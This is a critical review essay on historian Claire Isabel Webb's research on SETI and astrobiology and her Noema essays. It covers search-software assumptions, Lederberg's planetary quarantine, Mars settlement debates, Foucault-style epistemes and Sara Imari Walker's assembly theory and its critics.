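# Claire Isabel Webb's Noema Essays on Alien Life, Artificial Intelligence and Human Futures

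## Webb's research and where AI appears in her writing

Claire Isabel Webb is a historian and anthropologist of science who studies how scientists look for life and intelligence beyond Earth. She directs the Future Humans program at the Berggruen Institute, a research institute concerned with philosophy and governance. She is also an associate editor of its magazine, Noema, which has published three of her essays. Her main subject is alien life. Artificial intelligence is mostly a minor topic in her writing, appearing as a tool that astronomers use or as a form that an alien might take.

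Webb draws on two scientific fields. SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, looks mostly for radio signals or other traces of technology. Exobiology, which scientists now usually call astrobiology, studies possible life beyond Earth, which in practice has mostly meant microbes. The term "imaginary" comes from the social sciences and means a shared picture of a possible future that guides what people build, fund and regulate.

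Webb herself uses the word "imaginary" in her doctoral dissertation, *Technologies of Perception* (2020). She describes a "planets-as-islands imaginary" among the exobiologists of the 1950s and 1960s, who pictured other planets both as fragile places to protect and as stepping stones for exploration. Her introduction never defines the term, and she uses it loosely, for images and comparisons as much as for plans.

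Webb came to the subject through astronomy. In the summer of 2008, as an undergraduate at Vassar College, she interned at the SETI Institute in California, which the astronomer Jill Tarter had co-founded. She then went to MIT for a doctorate in history, anthropology and the social study of science, and in 2016 she began fieldwork with Breakthrough Listen, a SETI group at the University of California, Berkeley. The billionaire Yuri Milner had promised $100 million over ten years for the search. Webb ran observing sessions on the Parkes radio telescope in Australia by remote control. She once lost the group much of a night's data because she went out to dinner after high winds had stopped the telescope and didn't know that the winds had since dropped. In her last year as a student she also worked for the group part-time. MIT awarded her the doctorate in September 2020.

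### Searching for what nobody has observed

In her 2017 grant application, *Technologies of Perception*, Webb asks how two communities of scientists who build experiments around "missing objects" decide what to build. This problem runs through all this work.

In most sciences, one discovery helps with the next. The historian Hans-Jörg Rheinberger describes how something scientists only vaguely understand can become a reliable tool for further experiments. Webb points out that this never happens in SETI or exobiology. Nobody has a first alien signal to help tune the search for a second, or a Martian microbe to compare with the next sample. She calls this "knowability held in abeyance", and the searches "experiments of anticipation". The scientists have to decide in advance what a signal or microbe would look like, and then build instruments to detect it.

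Exobiologists and SETI researchers have only Earth to reason from. The exobiologists, led by the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg, hoped that biology would follow common rules across the universe. They pressed NASA to sterilize its probes because a stray microbe from Earth could ruin the evidence. SETI relies on what its practitioners call commensurability, a common standard of measurement. Humans and aliens must both have radio, and the signal must reach a telescope that is pointing the right way and tuned to the right frequency.

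The choice of search frequency mixed physics with guesswork about aliens. In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed searching at a wavelength of 21 centimeters, or 1420 megahertz, where hydrogen atoms emit. They reasoned that every observer in the universe must know this frequency. The astronomer Frank Drake tried it in 1960 at Green Bank, West Virginia, and heard static. The engineer Bernard Oliver later added that hydroxyl, a molecule of one oxygen and one hydrogen atom, emits between 1612 and 1720 megahertz. Hydrogen and hydroxyl together make water, so he named the range between their frequencies the "water hole" and suggested that species might meet there.

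Part of this doesn't depend on assumptions about aliens. The galaxy is noisy below about 1 gigahertz, and the Earth's atmosphere absorbs much of the signal above about 10, so the band in between is a good place to listen. The case for the water hole also assumes that aliens notice the same chemistry, attach the same importance to it and expect others to do so too.

### What one search program assumes

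Webb also traces such assumptions in software. The astronomer Emilio Enríquez wrote the program TurboSETI for Breakthrough Listen to sift recordings from the Green Bank Telescope. The telescope records while pointing at a star, then while pointing slightly away from it, and does this three times, making six recordings in all.

TurboSETI searches the on-star recordings for a spike of power in a band of frequencies a few hertz wide. By default, the spike must reach ten times the noise level, and its frequency must drift. A transmitter on another planet moves relative to a telescope on the turning Earth, so the frequency that arrives should slide slowly up or down, much as a siren's pitch falls when an ambulance passes. A signal whose frequency stays constant probably comes from nearby. A spike that passes both tests is a "hit". Hits that appear when the telescope points at the star and vanish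 when it points away make an "event", which an astronomer examines more closely. If the same signal appears in both sets of recordings, the team attributes it to a satellite, a radar or a phone and discards it.

Each step is a sensible way to remove human interference, but each also narrows the range of aliens the search could detect. They must use radio, concentrate their power in a narrow band, and keep transmitting for a while. The files with the finest frequency detail add up power over 18 seconds at a time, so a signal that lasts 15 seconds registers at 15/18, or about 83 percent, of full strength. A half-second burst registers at under 3 percent and would have to be 36 times as bright to register at full strength. People on the project described some of their choices about the data to Webb as "somewhat arbitrary" and even "intuitive".

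Researchers also can't always reanalyze the data later with different assumptions. A six-hour session at Green Bank can produce close to 500 terabytes, and the group deletes about 95 percent of its raw data to free disk space. It keeps compressed versions, including one with fine detail in time, but the information lost in compression can't be recovered.

Another Breakthrough Listen experiment, SPANDAK, is based on much larger assumptions about the sender. Gas between the stars delays low radio frequencies more than high ones, so in a natural pulse the high frequencies arrive first. SPANDAK, the work of postdoctoral researcher Vishal Gajjar, looks for pulses in which the low frequencies arrive first. To send one on purpose, aliens would have to know what natural pulses look like, guess that distant astronomers know it too, and want those astronomers to notice.

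Tarter has long insisted that SETI looks only for technology, as a stand-in for intelligence. Webb responds that the searches also assume the alien has intentions. She borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance," which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Part of her evidence is the scientists' own wording. In a 2010 paper, Andrew Siemion, who directs the Berkeley SETI center, and his colleagues start from a civilization "wishing to make contact" and work out what it would transmit.

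This fits SPANDAK very well and TurboSETI less well. When Breakthrough Listen first used the Green Bank Telescope, in December 2015, it observed Voyager 1, the NASA probe launched in 1977. The probe's narrow signal stands out in the data, although it is meant only for the probe's controllers. So a search for narrow signals requires a sender with a radio, but not one that wants to contact strangers. Webb partly allows for this when she remarks that even "leakage", the stray radio that a civilization gives off in its ordinary activity, was sent deliberately by somebody, just not to us. But that is a much weaker kind of intention, and it tells an astronomer little about the sender.

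Webb also cites a practical reason to hope for senders who want attention. Michael Lachmann, M. E. J. Newman and Cristopher Moore argued in 2004 that a message coded as efficiently as possible would look, to anyone without the code, like the ordinary glow of a warm object. Senders who coded their messages this way and did not care about being noticed might be impossible to distinguish from a natural source.

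### Reflexive alienation

SPANDAK is a clear case of what Webb calls "reflexive alienation", which is also the title of the book she is working on. She explains the idea most plainly in the Berggruen Institute's *Reflexive Alienation*, a 2023 essay for the catalogue of an exhibition by the artist Dario Robleto. Reflexive alienation is the practice of "imagining Others imagining us". The alienation is stepping outside the human point of view to ask how an alien would see Earth, and it is reflexive because the answer is a picture of humans. Robleto's sculptures, which he conceives as gifts for aliens, do this with emotions, while SETI does it with technology.

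In the dissertation, Webb finds scientists making three kinds of comparison: aliens as the makers of artifacts, aliens and humans as animals of different rank, and aliens as something like angels. Her example of the first is KIC 8462852, or Tabby's Star, which dimmed irregularly, at times by 20 percent. Some astronomers wondered whether a swarm of alien structures was blocking the light, though dust is the more likely cause. Breakthrough Listen usually observes a target for half an hour at most, but it observed this star for 25 hours and, against its normal practice, kept all 600 terabytes of data. "Because we thought it was special, we took observations in a special way," the astronomer Sofia Sheikh told Webb.

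She draws heavily on Steve Croft, a senior scientist in the group, for the animal comparison. He said that people would understand an alien signal about as well as his dog Laika understands a door, which she knows opens without knowing that somebody hung it on hinges. The angel comparison comes from scientists such as the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb, who likens humans faced with alien technology to a cave dweller who takes a phone for a nice rock. Tarter imagines aliens who have outgrown war. The reasoning is that a civilization that lasted long enough for its signal to reach us survived its own nuclear and climate dangers, so perhaps humans can too.

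Webb is fond of this optimism. In an interview with the podcast Time to Eat the Dogs, *Searching for Life Beyond Earth* (2019), part of which appeared in Lit Hub's *Would E.T. Have Compassion for Us?*, she calls the SETI scientists' view of the alien "very hopeful and lovely". That sympathy got her four years of access, and both it and her part-time job in the group are relevant to judging her account. Anyone can check what she writes about thresholds and file formats, but her description of how the scientists imagine the alien rests on conversations with a few people, some of them joking. Her general claim that humans imagine aliens in human terms is hard to dispute and so not very informative on its own. It becomes interesting where she can tie it to a specific setting in a program, as she does with SPANDAK.

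### AI in the dissertation and the Noema essays

In her 2020 dissertation, Webb mentions in passing that postdocs at Breakthrough Listen were trying out machine learning on the data. Her Berggruen Institute essay has one sentence on astronomers who train machine-learning programs to look for patterns that any technical species might know, such as prime numbers.

In a footnote in the dissertation, Webb responds to a question from the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who sat on her committee. After reading a draft, Haslanger asked whether signals from machines would be enough, and whether they would still be enough if no intelligent being had designed the machines. She had good reason to ask, because Dennett's intentional stance applies to a thermostat as readily as to a person. Webb replied that it might not matter to the scientists. Gajjar had speculated to her in August 2019 that AIs might be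 the only products of organic life with the time and technology to communicate between stars. "ET might, in the end, be a machine," Webb writes, adding that she plans to explore the matter at the Berggruen Institute.

Elsewhere she reports similar ideas from other people. Robert Bradbury proposed "Matrioshka Brains", layers of computers that enclose a star and run on its energy, and Tarter wrote in 2001 of nearly immortal robots that outlast their makers. All of this is about machines that aliens might have built, and none of it is an argument about the AI systems that people are building.

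In July 2026, Noema's author page, *Claire Isabel Webb*, listed three essays:

- "Worlds Beyond Ours" (February 18, 2021), on what living beyond Earth would demand of humans. It does not discuss AI.
- "The Ladder, The Sphere And The Rhizome" (March 15, 2022), on dividing the past into periods of knowledge. It names AI once.
- An essay with the astrobiologist Sara Imari Walker (April 1, 2025), on how a new definition of life might help scientists find alien worlds. AI is not its main subject.

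AI is more prominent in descriptions of her job. The Berggruen Institute's biography, *Claire Isabel Webb*, lists AIs with microbes, sperm whales and possible aliens as entities that future humans will have to relate to. According to *Claire Isabel Webb*, a biography from the San Francisco arts organization Gray Area, she founded the Future Humans program and has run a Berggruen workshop on the philosophy and future of consciousness since 2023. Her more direct remarks about AI come from talks and the institute's own texts.

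## Two essays on how the present shapes imagined futures

Webb's two solo essays for Noema are about how people's circumstances shape the way they imagine other times and places. In *Worlds Beyond Ours* (2021), she argues that people imagine life beyond Earth through what they fear at home. In *The Ladder, The Sphere And The Rhizome* (2022), she makes a looser claim, that how we divide up the past affects the futures we can imagine. The earlier essay has better evidence because it traces one worry from a dinner conversation to government policy.

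### A dinner in Calcutta

Webb divides *Worlds Beyond Ours* into three stages: annihilation, interconnection and escape. She pairs an anxiety with a moment in each stage, linking nuclear war with the launch of Sputnik in 1957, environmental damage with a photograph of Earth in 1972, and the coronavirus with Elon Musk's plans for Mars in January 2021. In her account, fear of disaster on Earth leads people to look for other worlds, and seeing Earth from outside changes what they want for it.

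The first stage begins with Joshua Lederberg, the microbiologist who pressed NASA to sterilize its probes. A month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, he visited J. B. S. Haldane in Calcutta on his way home from Australia. Haldane, a British biologist and communist, was known for the idea that life began in a "primordial soup" of chemicals. There was a lunar eclipse that night, and it was the fortieth anniversary of the October Revolution. Over dinner the two men wondered whether the Soviets might celebrate by setting off a nuclear bomb, a "red star", on the Moon. They worked out that people on Earth would see it. In Webb's telling, they also concluded that the blast would spoil any chance of finding traces of lunar life, and the conversation pushed Lederberg toward exobiology.

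Lederberg told the story more than once, and his versions differ. *Sputnik + 30* (1987), a short memoir, describes the red star and the calculation much as Webb does. But he was going home to the University of Wisconsin, not to Stanford as Webb writes; he moved to Stanford in early 1959. He dates the dinner to November 6, but the anniversary and the eclipse both fell on November 7, so Webb's date is probably more accurate. Lederberg's *Memo on Initial Interest in Planetary Quarantine* (1976) doesn't mention a bomb. In that version, several guests were pro-Soviet and "almost gleeful" at the thought of another launch, perhaps one aimed at the Moon, and the group stayed up to look. The bomb, the most dramatic detail, therefore rests on Lederberg's memory of the evening thirty years later. In both versions, the evening left him worried that politics would come before science in space.

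In December 1957 Lederberg began writing memos to about a dozen prominent scientists. In one, *Lunar Biology?*, he urged biologists to plan before they lost a unique opportunity. On February 8, 1958, the council of the National Academy of Sciences formally expressed concern. CETEX, an international committee, met in May and agreed that early experiments might spoil later research. The Academy then set up the Space Science Board to advise on space research, and Lederberg ran its panel on planetary quarantine.

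Webb quotes a 1959 report from the group he chaired, which warned that bringing radioactivity to another planet could greatly affect anything living there. She also cites a 1961 report in which the Board suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate on sterilization. According to the Space Science Board's *Space Probe Sterilization* (1963), the Board had already asked the government in September 1959 for an immediate study of how to sterilize probes without disrupting how engineers designed and assembled them. The Board also noted a Soviet press report that technicians had decontaminated that month's Moon rocket before launch. Before the first Moon landing in 1969, NASA adopted the Board's advice on sterilizing outgoing spacecraft and quarantining returned samples, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Launching a New Science*.

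This is the best example in either essay of an imaginary shaping policy. No probe had reached Mars and nobody had found a microbe there, but the picture of a spoiled planet led to committees, cleaning procedures and quarantine rules within a few years. The rules outlasted the Cold War. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to avoid harmful contamination, and according to the *Assessment of the Report of NASA's Planetary Protection Independent Review Board* (2020), all spacefaring nations use the guidelines of the Committee on Space Research, an international body.

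Webb is less convincing about what the scientists were afraid of. She writes that the 1959 group transported fears of nuclear war to other planets, but Lederberg's explanation is more mundane. He expected the first probes to crash, which could scatter radioactive material from their electric generators. In *Joshua Lederberg* (2000), an interview by the historian Audra Wolfe, he put radioactive waste first and called spores a somewhat less likely problem. A later expedition might find microbes and be unable to tell whether they were Martian or left by an earlier mission. Above all, he said, it bothered him that the space program gave no thought to science and was "more a circus for amusement". He did see some good in the spectacle, since a show of force in space was better than another Hiroshima.

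He had also been curious about extraterrestrial life since childhood, and his work on microbial genetics had already led him to questions about the origin of life. The Cold War gave him a sense of urgency and an audience, but he most feared losing an experiment that nobody could repeat.

Once the worry reached the committees, the scientists estimated how many microbes a spacecraft would carry and how many might survive in conditions like those on Mars, then calculated how many they could tolerate at launch. WESTEX, the western half of Lederberg's panel, complained to the Board about the international committee's view that sunlight would sterilize the outside of a spacecraft during the flight. Nobody had observed the danger, and in that sense it was imaginary, but biologists could still be more or less right about it.

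### Earth seen whole

Webb's second stage links exobiology to the environmental movement. She starts with Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), on the harm done by pesticides, then turns to the photographs of Earth from space, which made the planet look whole and fragile. She correctly credits the most famous of these, the "Blue Marble", to the crew of Apollo 17 in December 1972, but later in the essay assigns it to Apollo 11, which flew in 1969.

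Webb moves from the photographs to the Gaia hypothesis of James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis, the idea that living things and their surroundings together keep Earth fit for life. She says this self-regulating Earth became a blueprint for spacecraft and for settlements on other worlds. Her main evidence is a 1979 report by the Space Science Board on keeping people alive in space, which supports her only in part. The scientists admired Earth as the one ecological system that certainly regulates itself, but they found it too complicated to copy. They proposed combining natural components with human control rather than relying on self-regulation alone. They pictured a space station as "an array of separate apartments" for plants, animals, people and chemical processes, linked but each with its own light and temperature.

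The history of Gaia would have been a better example for Webb. Lovelock came to the idea in the mid-1960s, while advising NASA on how to detect life on Mars. He reasoned that living things would keep an atmosphere full of gases that otherwise react with each other and disappear, and then he looked at Earth's air in the same way. In this case the search for alien life did change how a scientist saw his own planet, before astronauts took the photographs that Webb starts from.

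### Musk, Mars and the lifeboat

The third stage begins on January 7, 2021, when a record 4,112 Americans died of the coronavirus and Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, became the richest person in the world. Webb treats his plan for a colony on Mars as a billionaire's escapist fantasy.

Webb's sharpest observation is that Musk wants to improve Mars with bombs and microbes, the same things that exobiologists of the 1950s and 1960s feared would ruin other worlds. Musk has said that about 10,000 nuclear bombs could thaw the Martian ice caps and release enough greenhouse gas to make an atmosphere, a plan that NASA has dismissed. He and the geneticist Craig Venter have also planned to print bacteria on Mars to aid this process. If Mars has microbes of its own, either project could destroy the evidence before anybody finds it, which is what Lederberg wanted to prevent. By 2020 NASA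 had convened a board to consider updating the international contamination guidelines, because private groups wanted to explore and use Mars.

Her political charge, that Musk has put "individualism over nationalism, money power over patriotism", is weaker. SpaceX grew up as a government contractor. Tutton (2020), in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries as Techno-Optimism*, describes how Musk went to the Senate and then to court to break a Boeing and Lockheed Martin partnership's hold on military launches. In 2014 SpaceX won its first contract to launch a national security payload. Tutton, a sociologist, thinks such visions could harm both people and the planet, but he also notes that Musk and his supporters promise that settling space will improve life on Earth. Even in the tweet that Webb holds against him, Musk divides his fortune between problems on Earth and a colony on Mars.

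Webb also reported that SpaceX was testing its Starship rocket to take private passengers to Mars by 2026. As of early December 2026, nobody has traveled to Mars. This is a good reason to distrust Musk's schedules, but it doesn't settle whether a colony would be worth having.

Advocates of settlement mostly defend it as insurance. All humans live on one planet, so a large enough catastrophe could kill everyone. A colony that could survive without supplies from Earth would let the species continue. Webb objects that such projects offer "salvation of the few". Other critics have made the same objection, including the philosopher Konrad Szocik, who asked of space refuges, "A refuge for whom?" In *We the Living* (2026), the astronomer Milan Ćirković replies that nobody would ask that about a lifeboat, and that it makes more sense to find out first whether the refuge works. He also compares settlement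 to the eradication of smallpox. In the 1970s the campaign continued in places such as Somalia and West Bengal, long after the disease had disappeared from Chicago, and nobody doubted that it benefited humanity as a whole.

The lifeboat comparison works because, if it matters that there are people in the future, a few survivors are much better than none. The complaint that most people would die applies to the catastrophe, not to the colony. The smallpox comparison is less apt, because ending the disease also protected Chicago from its return, whereas a Mars colony would do nothing for the people dying on Earth. The philosopher James Johnson-Schwartz and colleagues make this point in a passage that Ćirković quotes in order to reject, saying that the direct beneficiaries would be the settlers and their descendants. So the colony's value as insurance depends on how much one cares about the survival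 of the species, apart from the survival of anyone now alive.

It also depends on whether a colony could sustain itself. Zach Weinersmith, co-author of *A City on Mars*, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he was excited about settlement at first but became pessimistic as he learned about the scientific, social and legal obstacles. Some are very basic, such as not knowing whether people can have children in space.

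Webb raises a better objection when she asks whether humans will take their troubles with them, though she doesn't pursue it. A refuge in space wouldn't protect humanity from a danger that settlers brought along, and war might be one. The political scientist Daniel Deudney has argued that settlers would split into hostile new species and eventually fight a war of extermination. The National Space Society's *Critique of A City on Mars* replies that the distances would make it harder to destroy everybody quickly. Both sides are guessing about societies that don't exist, but they are at least disagreeing about whether settling space would protect humanity from extinction.

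Webb also draws on the anthropologist David Valentine, who spent years among space entrepreneurs. She says he uses the term "exit strategies" for capitalist projects that aim to make space profitable and build havens from the perils of Earth. The phrase comes from the title of his 2012 article, where he seems to have meant something rather different. Investors use an exit strategy to sell a stake and collect the profit. Dovey (2020) explains in *The privatisation of space* that, in Valentine's view, investors in space companies don't really have one. The companies promise them adventure and meaning as part of the return. In *Three Cheers for Pioneers*, a review of the anthropology of outer space, Mandel says that the article connects investors' short-term expectations with hopes for long-term human survival. The title may well be a pun on leaving Earth, so Webb is not entirely wrong. But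 she makes profit the driving force, while Valentine stresses that it isn't the only one.

He is also much less hostile to the settlers than Webb, who uses his phrase for the kind of critique he was trying to avoid. In *Failure and the Future*, a post on the CASTAC blog, he writes that the people he studied do not necessarily see space "as a site of escape from Earth". They see many different places, each requiring its own thinking about everything from gravity to haircuts. He adds that it would be dangerous to dismiss the better plans as fantasy, because so much labor and money goes into them. In *Relational Space*, Battaglia, Valentine and Olson likewise ask anthropologists for more than critiques of "capitalism in space".

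### The ladder, the sphere and the rhizome

In *The Ladder, The Sphere And The Rhizome*, Webb turns from the fears of particular decades to whole periods of thought. She borrows the French philosopher Michel Foucault's term "episteme", meaning the conditions that determine what can count as knowledge in a given period, and proposes three shapes that such periods have taken.

The ladder is the "great chain of being", which the philosopher Arthur Lovejoy described in lectures at Harvard in 1933. Everything that exists has a rank on it, and each kind shades into the next. In Aristotle's version, a lion stood above a rabbit and a sapphire above sand. Webb's best example is Immanuel Kant, who extended the ladder across the solar system. He wrote that humans need not envy the sublime beings of Jupiter and Saturn, because humans could look down on the lower beings of Venus and Mercury. The SETI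 scientists Webb studied were still using the ladder when they talked of dogs and angels.

Webb begins her account of the sphere with the ancient Greek idea that a great body of water, the Okeanos, surrounded the world. She then turns to the astronomer Ptolemy, who put Earth at the center of the universe, with the Sun, planets and stars circling it. Copernicus later put the Sun at the center. Her modern example is Gaia, which treats Earth as a single bounded sphere of life.

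A rhizome is an underground stem that can send out roots anywhere and regrow when cut in two. In the 1970s the French thinkers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari used it as an image for systems that have no beginning or end. Webb illustrates it with *Armillaria ostoyae*, a fungus in eastern Oregon that may be among the largest and oldest organisms on Earth. It spreads by strands that carry nutrients to its distant parts. She suggests that this shape suits the present best, now that biologists know how much the microbes living in and on us affect our health and behavior, which makes a person look more like part of a tangled network than a step in a hierarchy.

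Webb calls these shapes epistemes, but she describes them as overlapping, which epistemes in Foucault's sense can't do. She quotes his view that in any culture, at any moment, there is "always only one episteme". A paragraph later, she writes that her orders have "appeared, overlapped and recurred" for thousands of years.

Webb's own examples suggest that she could avoid this problem by treating the shapes as metaphors. People can keep using a metaphor even when what they accept as knowledge changes completely. Aristotle's ladder belonged to a society that did not regard slaves as fully human or women as citizens. According to Webb, Locke and Kant kept the ladder but argued for political equality. The sphere fits both Ptolemy and Copernicus, so a historian who sorted the past by shape would miss one of the most famous breaks in the history of science. Read this way, the essay is a decent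 short history of images that people keep reusing. But if the images are only metaphors, they didn't determine what anyone could know, and it is harder to see how they shape the future. Webb hopes that thinking in rhizomes will teach people to take better care of other species, but she has no equivalent here of Lederberg's memos. She gives no example of someone who pictured the past differently and then acted differently.

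Toward the end, Webb turns to physics for things that fit none of her shapes, and wrongly writes that an MIT team observed correlations between photons from stars light-years apart. She appears to mean the "cosmic Bell tests", which physicists from MIT, Vienna and elsewhere published in 2017 and 2018. The entangled photons in those experiments came from a source on Earth. Measurements of entangled particles are more strongly correlated than they could be if each particle carried its own fixed instructions and nothing could travel faster than light.

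The color of the starlight, redder or bluer, determined which measurement the equipment made on each laboratory photon. Skeptics could otherwise argue that some hidden influence had fixed both the choice of measurement and the result. With starlight, that influence would have had to act hundreds of years ago, and with light from quasars, the bright centers of remote galaxies, billions of years ago. The experiments did not show that the stars were entangled with each other. Webb also says that entangled particles break the speed of light, but nobody can use them to send a message faster than light, and physicists still disagree about whether anything passes between them.

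Webb mentions AI once, near the beginning, where she writes that Descartes could not have predicted how the Enlightenment concept of reason "would be challenged by novel subjects like artificial intelligences centuries later". She doesn't say what the challenge is before turning to Foucault in the next paragraph. She might mean that a machine can reason without the thinking self that Descartes was so sure of, or that reason no longer sets humans apart. She could also have discussed AI in *Worlds Beyond Ours*, because Lederberg wrote in his 1976 memo that designing instruments to look for life on other planets had led him to use computers in science, and eventually to research artificial intelligence.

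## The 2025 essay with Sara Imari Walker on defining life

Webb's third piece for Noema, *A Roadmap To Alien Worlds* (2025), is an edited interview credited to both Walker and Webb. Webb interviews Walker, a theoretical physicist at Arizona State University, about Walker's theory. Walker wants astronomers to focus less on finding the particular molecules that life on Earth makes, and to ask how much history it took to produce everything they can detect on a planet.

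Neither speaker states a new definition of life, although Noema presents the piece as being about one. This fits Walker's view that life needs explaining more than defining, as described in *Some Assembly Required* (2024), American Scientist's review of her book *Life as No One Knows It*. Readers have to turn to her other work to learn what she would put in place of the usual definition.

### Why a search needs an idea of life

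Instruments built to find life, like the SETI programs Webb studied, depend on what their designers expect life to do. NASA's Viking landers looked for metabolism in the soil of Mars. In one experiment, the soil gave off radioactive gas, as it would have if microbes were eating the labeled nutrients, but another instrument failed to find the organic molecules that scientists expected. In *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*, Marshall, Mathis and colleagues (2021) attribute the ambiguity to the soil's chemistry, which nobody knew well enough to rule out a reaction without life.

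Gases detected by telescope pose the same problem. Astronomers tentatively reported dimethyl sulfide, which marine microbes produce on Earth, in the atmosphere of the planet K2-18b. In *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note that the detection is inconclusive and that the gas also occurs in comet dust.

The best-known definition of life, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", came from a NASA working group. Walker doesn't discuss it in the interview, but she rejects it elsewhere. In another Noema essay, *AI Is Life*, she objects that only populations evolve, so no individual animal would qualify, and she asks why life must be chemical. In *Life doesn't have to be biological*, she adds that the definition has not helped anyone design an instrument to find alien life. That is the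 most serious complaint for a search, because a probe that collects one sample can't run long enough to detect whether it evolves.

### A planet's memory

Walker's alternative starts from the idea that living things preserve their past. The inner structure of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, has changed less in four billion years than most rocks. If some objects can exist only after a long process of evolution, finding one is evidence of that process, even if an astronomer knows nothing else about the planet's history. Walker calls this history the planet's "acquired memory".

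She also argues that the details will differ from planet to planet. Flying animals anywhere will probably have something like wings, because the laws of physics are the same, but the materials and shapes depend on what evolved before. Borrowing a joke from the chemist Lee Cronin, who first developed the theory she uses, she thinks expecting to find Earth's biochemistry on another planet is as odd as expecting to find TikTok there.

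Webb's best contribution is to contrast SETI with the search for gravitational waves, which Walker had offered as a model. Einstein's theory predicted the waves in 1916, and physicists detected them in 2015. By then, Webb says, they could predict the exact shape of the signal from two colliding black holes. SETI has no such theory of what it is looking for, the problem Webb studied in her dissertation. Walker agrees and offers assembly theory as a start.

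Walker comes closest to defining life in *AI Is Life*. She uses "life" for all objects that only evolution and selection can produce, and "alive" for things actively carrying on that process. A dead cat is therefore life but not alive. Technology also counts as life, since ChatGPT could not exist without human language, which could not exist without human evolution. Pencils count for the same reason, so the claim is less surprising than the essay's title suggests. Walker more boldly suggests that AI may be part of a major transition in evolution, like the one from single cells to bodies, because such transitions have brought new ways to store and pass on information.

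The interview mentions AIs once, when Walker gives "humans producing AIs" as an example of collective intelligence. She then says that a planet with a technosphere, meaning systems such as satellites and spacecraft, is more "alive" than one with only a biosphere, because it took more causes to produce. This is hard to reconcile with her own distinction between life and being alive. A long history would make a satellite life, but by her account being alive requires taking part in evolution now. Webb had already said that Earth's memory includes life and that "this life includes technologies". She doesn't question Walker's claim, and replies only that assembly theory can calculate the depth of causes Walker describes.

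### Counting the steps

Assembly theory tries to turn "how much history" into a number. The assembly index of an object is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it from basic parts, when the builder can reuse anything already built. The word ABRACADABRA, with single letters as the parts, takes seven:

1. A + B = AB
2. AB + R = ABR
3. ABR + A = ABRA
4. ABRA + C = ABRAC
5. ABRAC + A = ABRACA
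6. ABRACA + D = ABRACAD
7. ABRACAD + ABRA = ABRACADABRA

Adding one letter at a time would take ten steps. Reusing the block ABRA saves three.

For molecules, the parts are chemical bonds, excluding those to hydrogen. The index gives the shortest route that the rules of bonding allow. It ignores temperature, energy and everything else that makes real chemistry difficult, so a molecule may be much harder to make than its index suggests.

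A single complicated object might be a fluke, so the theory also counts copies. Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity*, a paper that Walker and Cronin co-wrote, give the formula for a whole collection:

A = Σ e^(aᵢ) × (nᵢ − 1) / N

Here aᵢ is the assembly index of each kind of object, nᵢ is its number of copies, and N is the total number of objects. An object with only one copy adds nothing. Each extra joining step multiplies an object's contribution by e, about 2.7, so a molecule with an index of 15 contributes about 22,000 times as much as an equally common one with an index of 5.

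Walker and her colleagues read a high total as a sign of selection. But they use "selection" for anything that makes some objects form more readily than others, including ordinary differences in reaction speed, so it also occurs in nonliving chemistry. Walker's definition of life therefore needs a threshold between selection that requires life and selection that doesn't, which researchers can find only by experiment.

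### The 2021 experiment

Marshall and colleagues, including Walker and Cronin, used mass spectrometry to look for this threshold. They first estimated it with a computer model of molecules forming at random. In the model, the chance of making a given molecule with an index between 15 and 20 fell to about one in 10²³, far too low for any instrument to detect the molecule.

They then needed a way to measure the index without knowing a molecule's structure. A tandem mass spectrometer picks out one kind of molecule, breaks it up and records the fragments as peaks. A molecule with many different parts should produce more peaks than a small or repetitive one. In tests on more than 100 known molecules, the number of peaks rose with the calculated index (correlation 0.89).

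The team used this relationship to score a wide range of samples, taking the highest value in each:

- **Living or made by living things:** *E. coli* bacteria, yeast, seawater, home-brewed beer, Scotch whisky and the complex natural product Taxol.
- **Once living:** coal, and yeast burned at 200 and 400 °C.
- **Made in the laboratory without biology:** short chains of amino acids, sugar mixtures and the products of Miller–Urey experiments, which send sparks through simple gases.
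- **Mineral:** extracts of quartz, limestone, sandstone and granite.
- **Blind:** samples whose origin the analysts did not know, including the Murchison meteorite, bay sediment and biological material about 14 million years old.

Only samples from living things scored above about 15. Some of these samples scored lower, including the bay sediment and some of the whisky, so a low score doesn't rule out life. The method also can't distinguish biology from technology, since a chemist can make complex molecules too.

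The result is encouraging, but it comes from a small number of non-living samples, only one from space. The instrument was also much more precise than those on planned missions. Because the team used a linear formula to convert the number of peaks into an index value, an index cutoff of 15 is equivalent to a cutoff at a certain number of peaks. The theory gives a reason to expect the cutoff, but counting peaks alone would have sorted the samples the same way.

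### Is it just compression?

The first major criticism is that the assembly index repackages old ideas from computer science. Lempel–Ziv compression programs shrink a file by finding repeated stretches and storing each only once, much as the index counts ABRA once. Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues argue in *On the Salient Limitations of the Methods of Assembly Theory* (preprint 2022, journal publication 2024) that the index is one of these compression methods, and that older complexity measures classify molecules better. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy* (2024) cites a correlation of 0.874 between the index for molecules and LZW, one of these programs.

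Kempes and colleagues reply that two measures can correlate without being the same. They give examples where the index and the compression measures disagree, and show that finding the true index is in a class of problems with no known fast general solution, whereas LZW runs quickly. They also deny trying to approximate algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Their example is a chain molecule that spells out the first 100 digits of the number *e*. A short program can generate those digits, but before life there were no computers to run it, so the molecule would be about as unlikely as a random chain of 100 units.

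Later work partly supports both sides. Bieniawski (2026) explains in *Assembly Theory and the Smallest Grammar Problem* that a string's assembly index equals the size of its smallest "straight-line program", a set of rules that each join two pieces. Compression researchers already study such programs, so the critics were right to group the index with compression measures. But the index is neither Lempel–Ziv compression nor Shannon entropy, which for a string depends only on how often each symbol occurs. The strings 01010101 and 00011101 have the same entropy because each has four zeros and four ones, but their indices are 3 and 6. When Bieniawski tested eight compression programs on difficult strings of zeros and ones, the best overestimated the index by 4 percent on average and a Lempel–Ziv variant by almost 11 percent.

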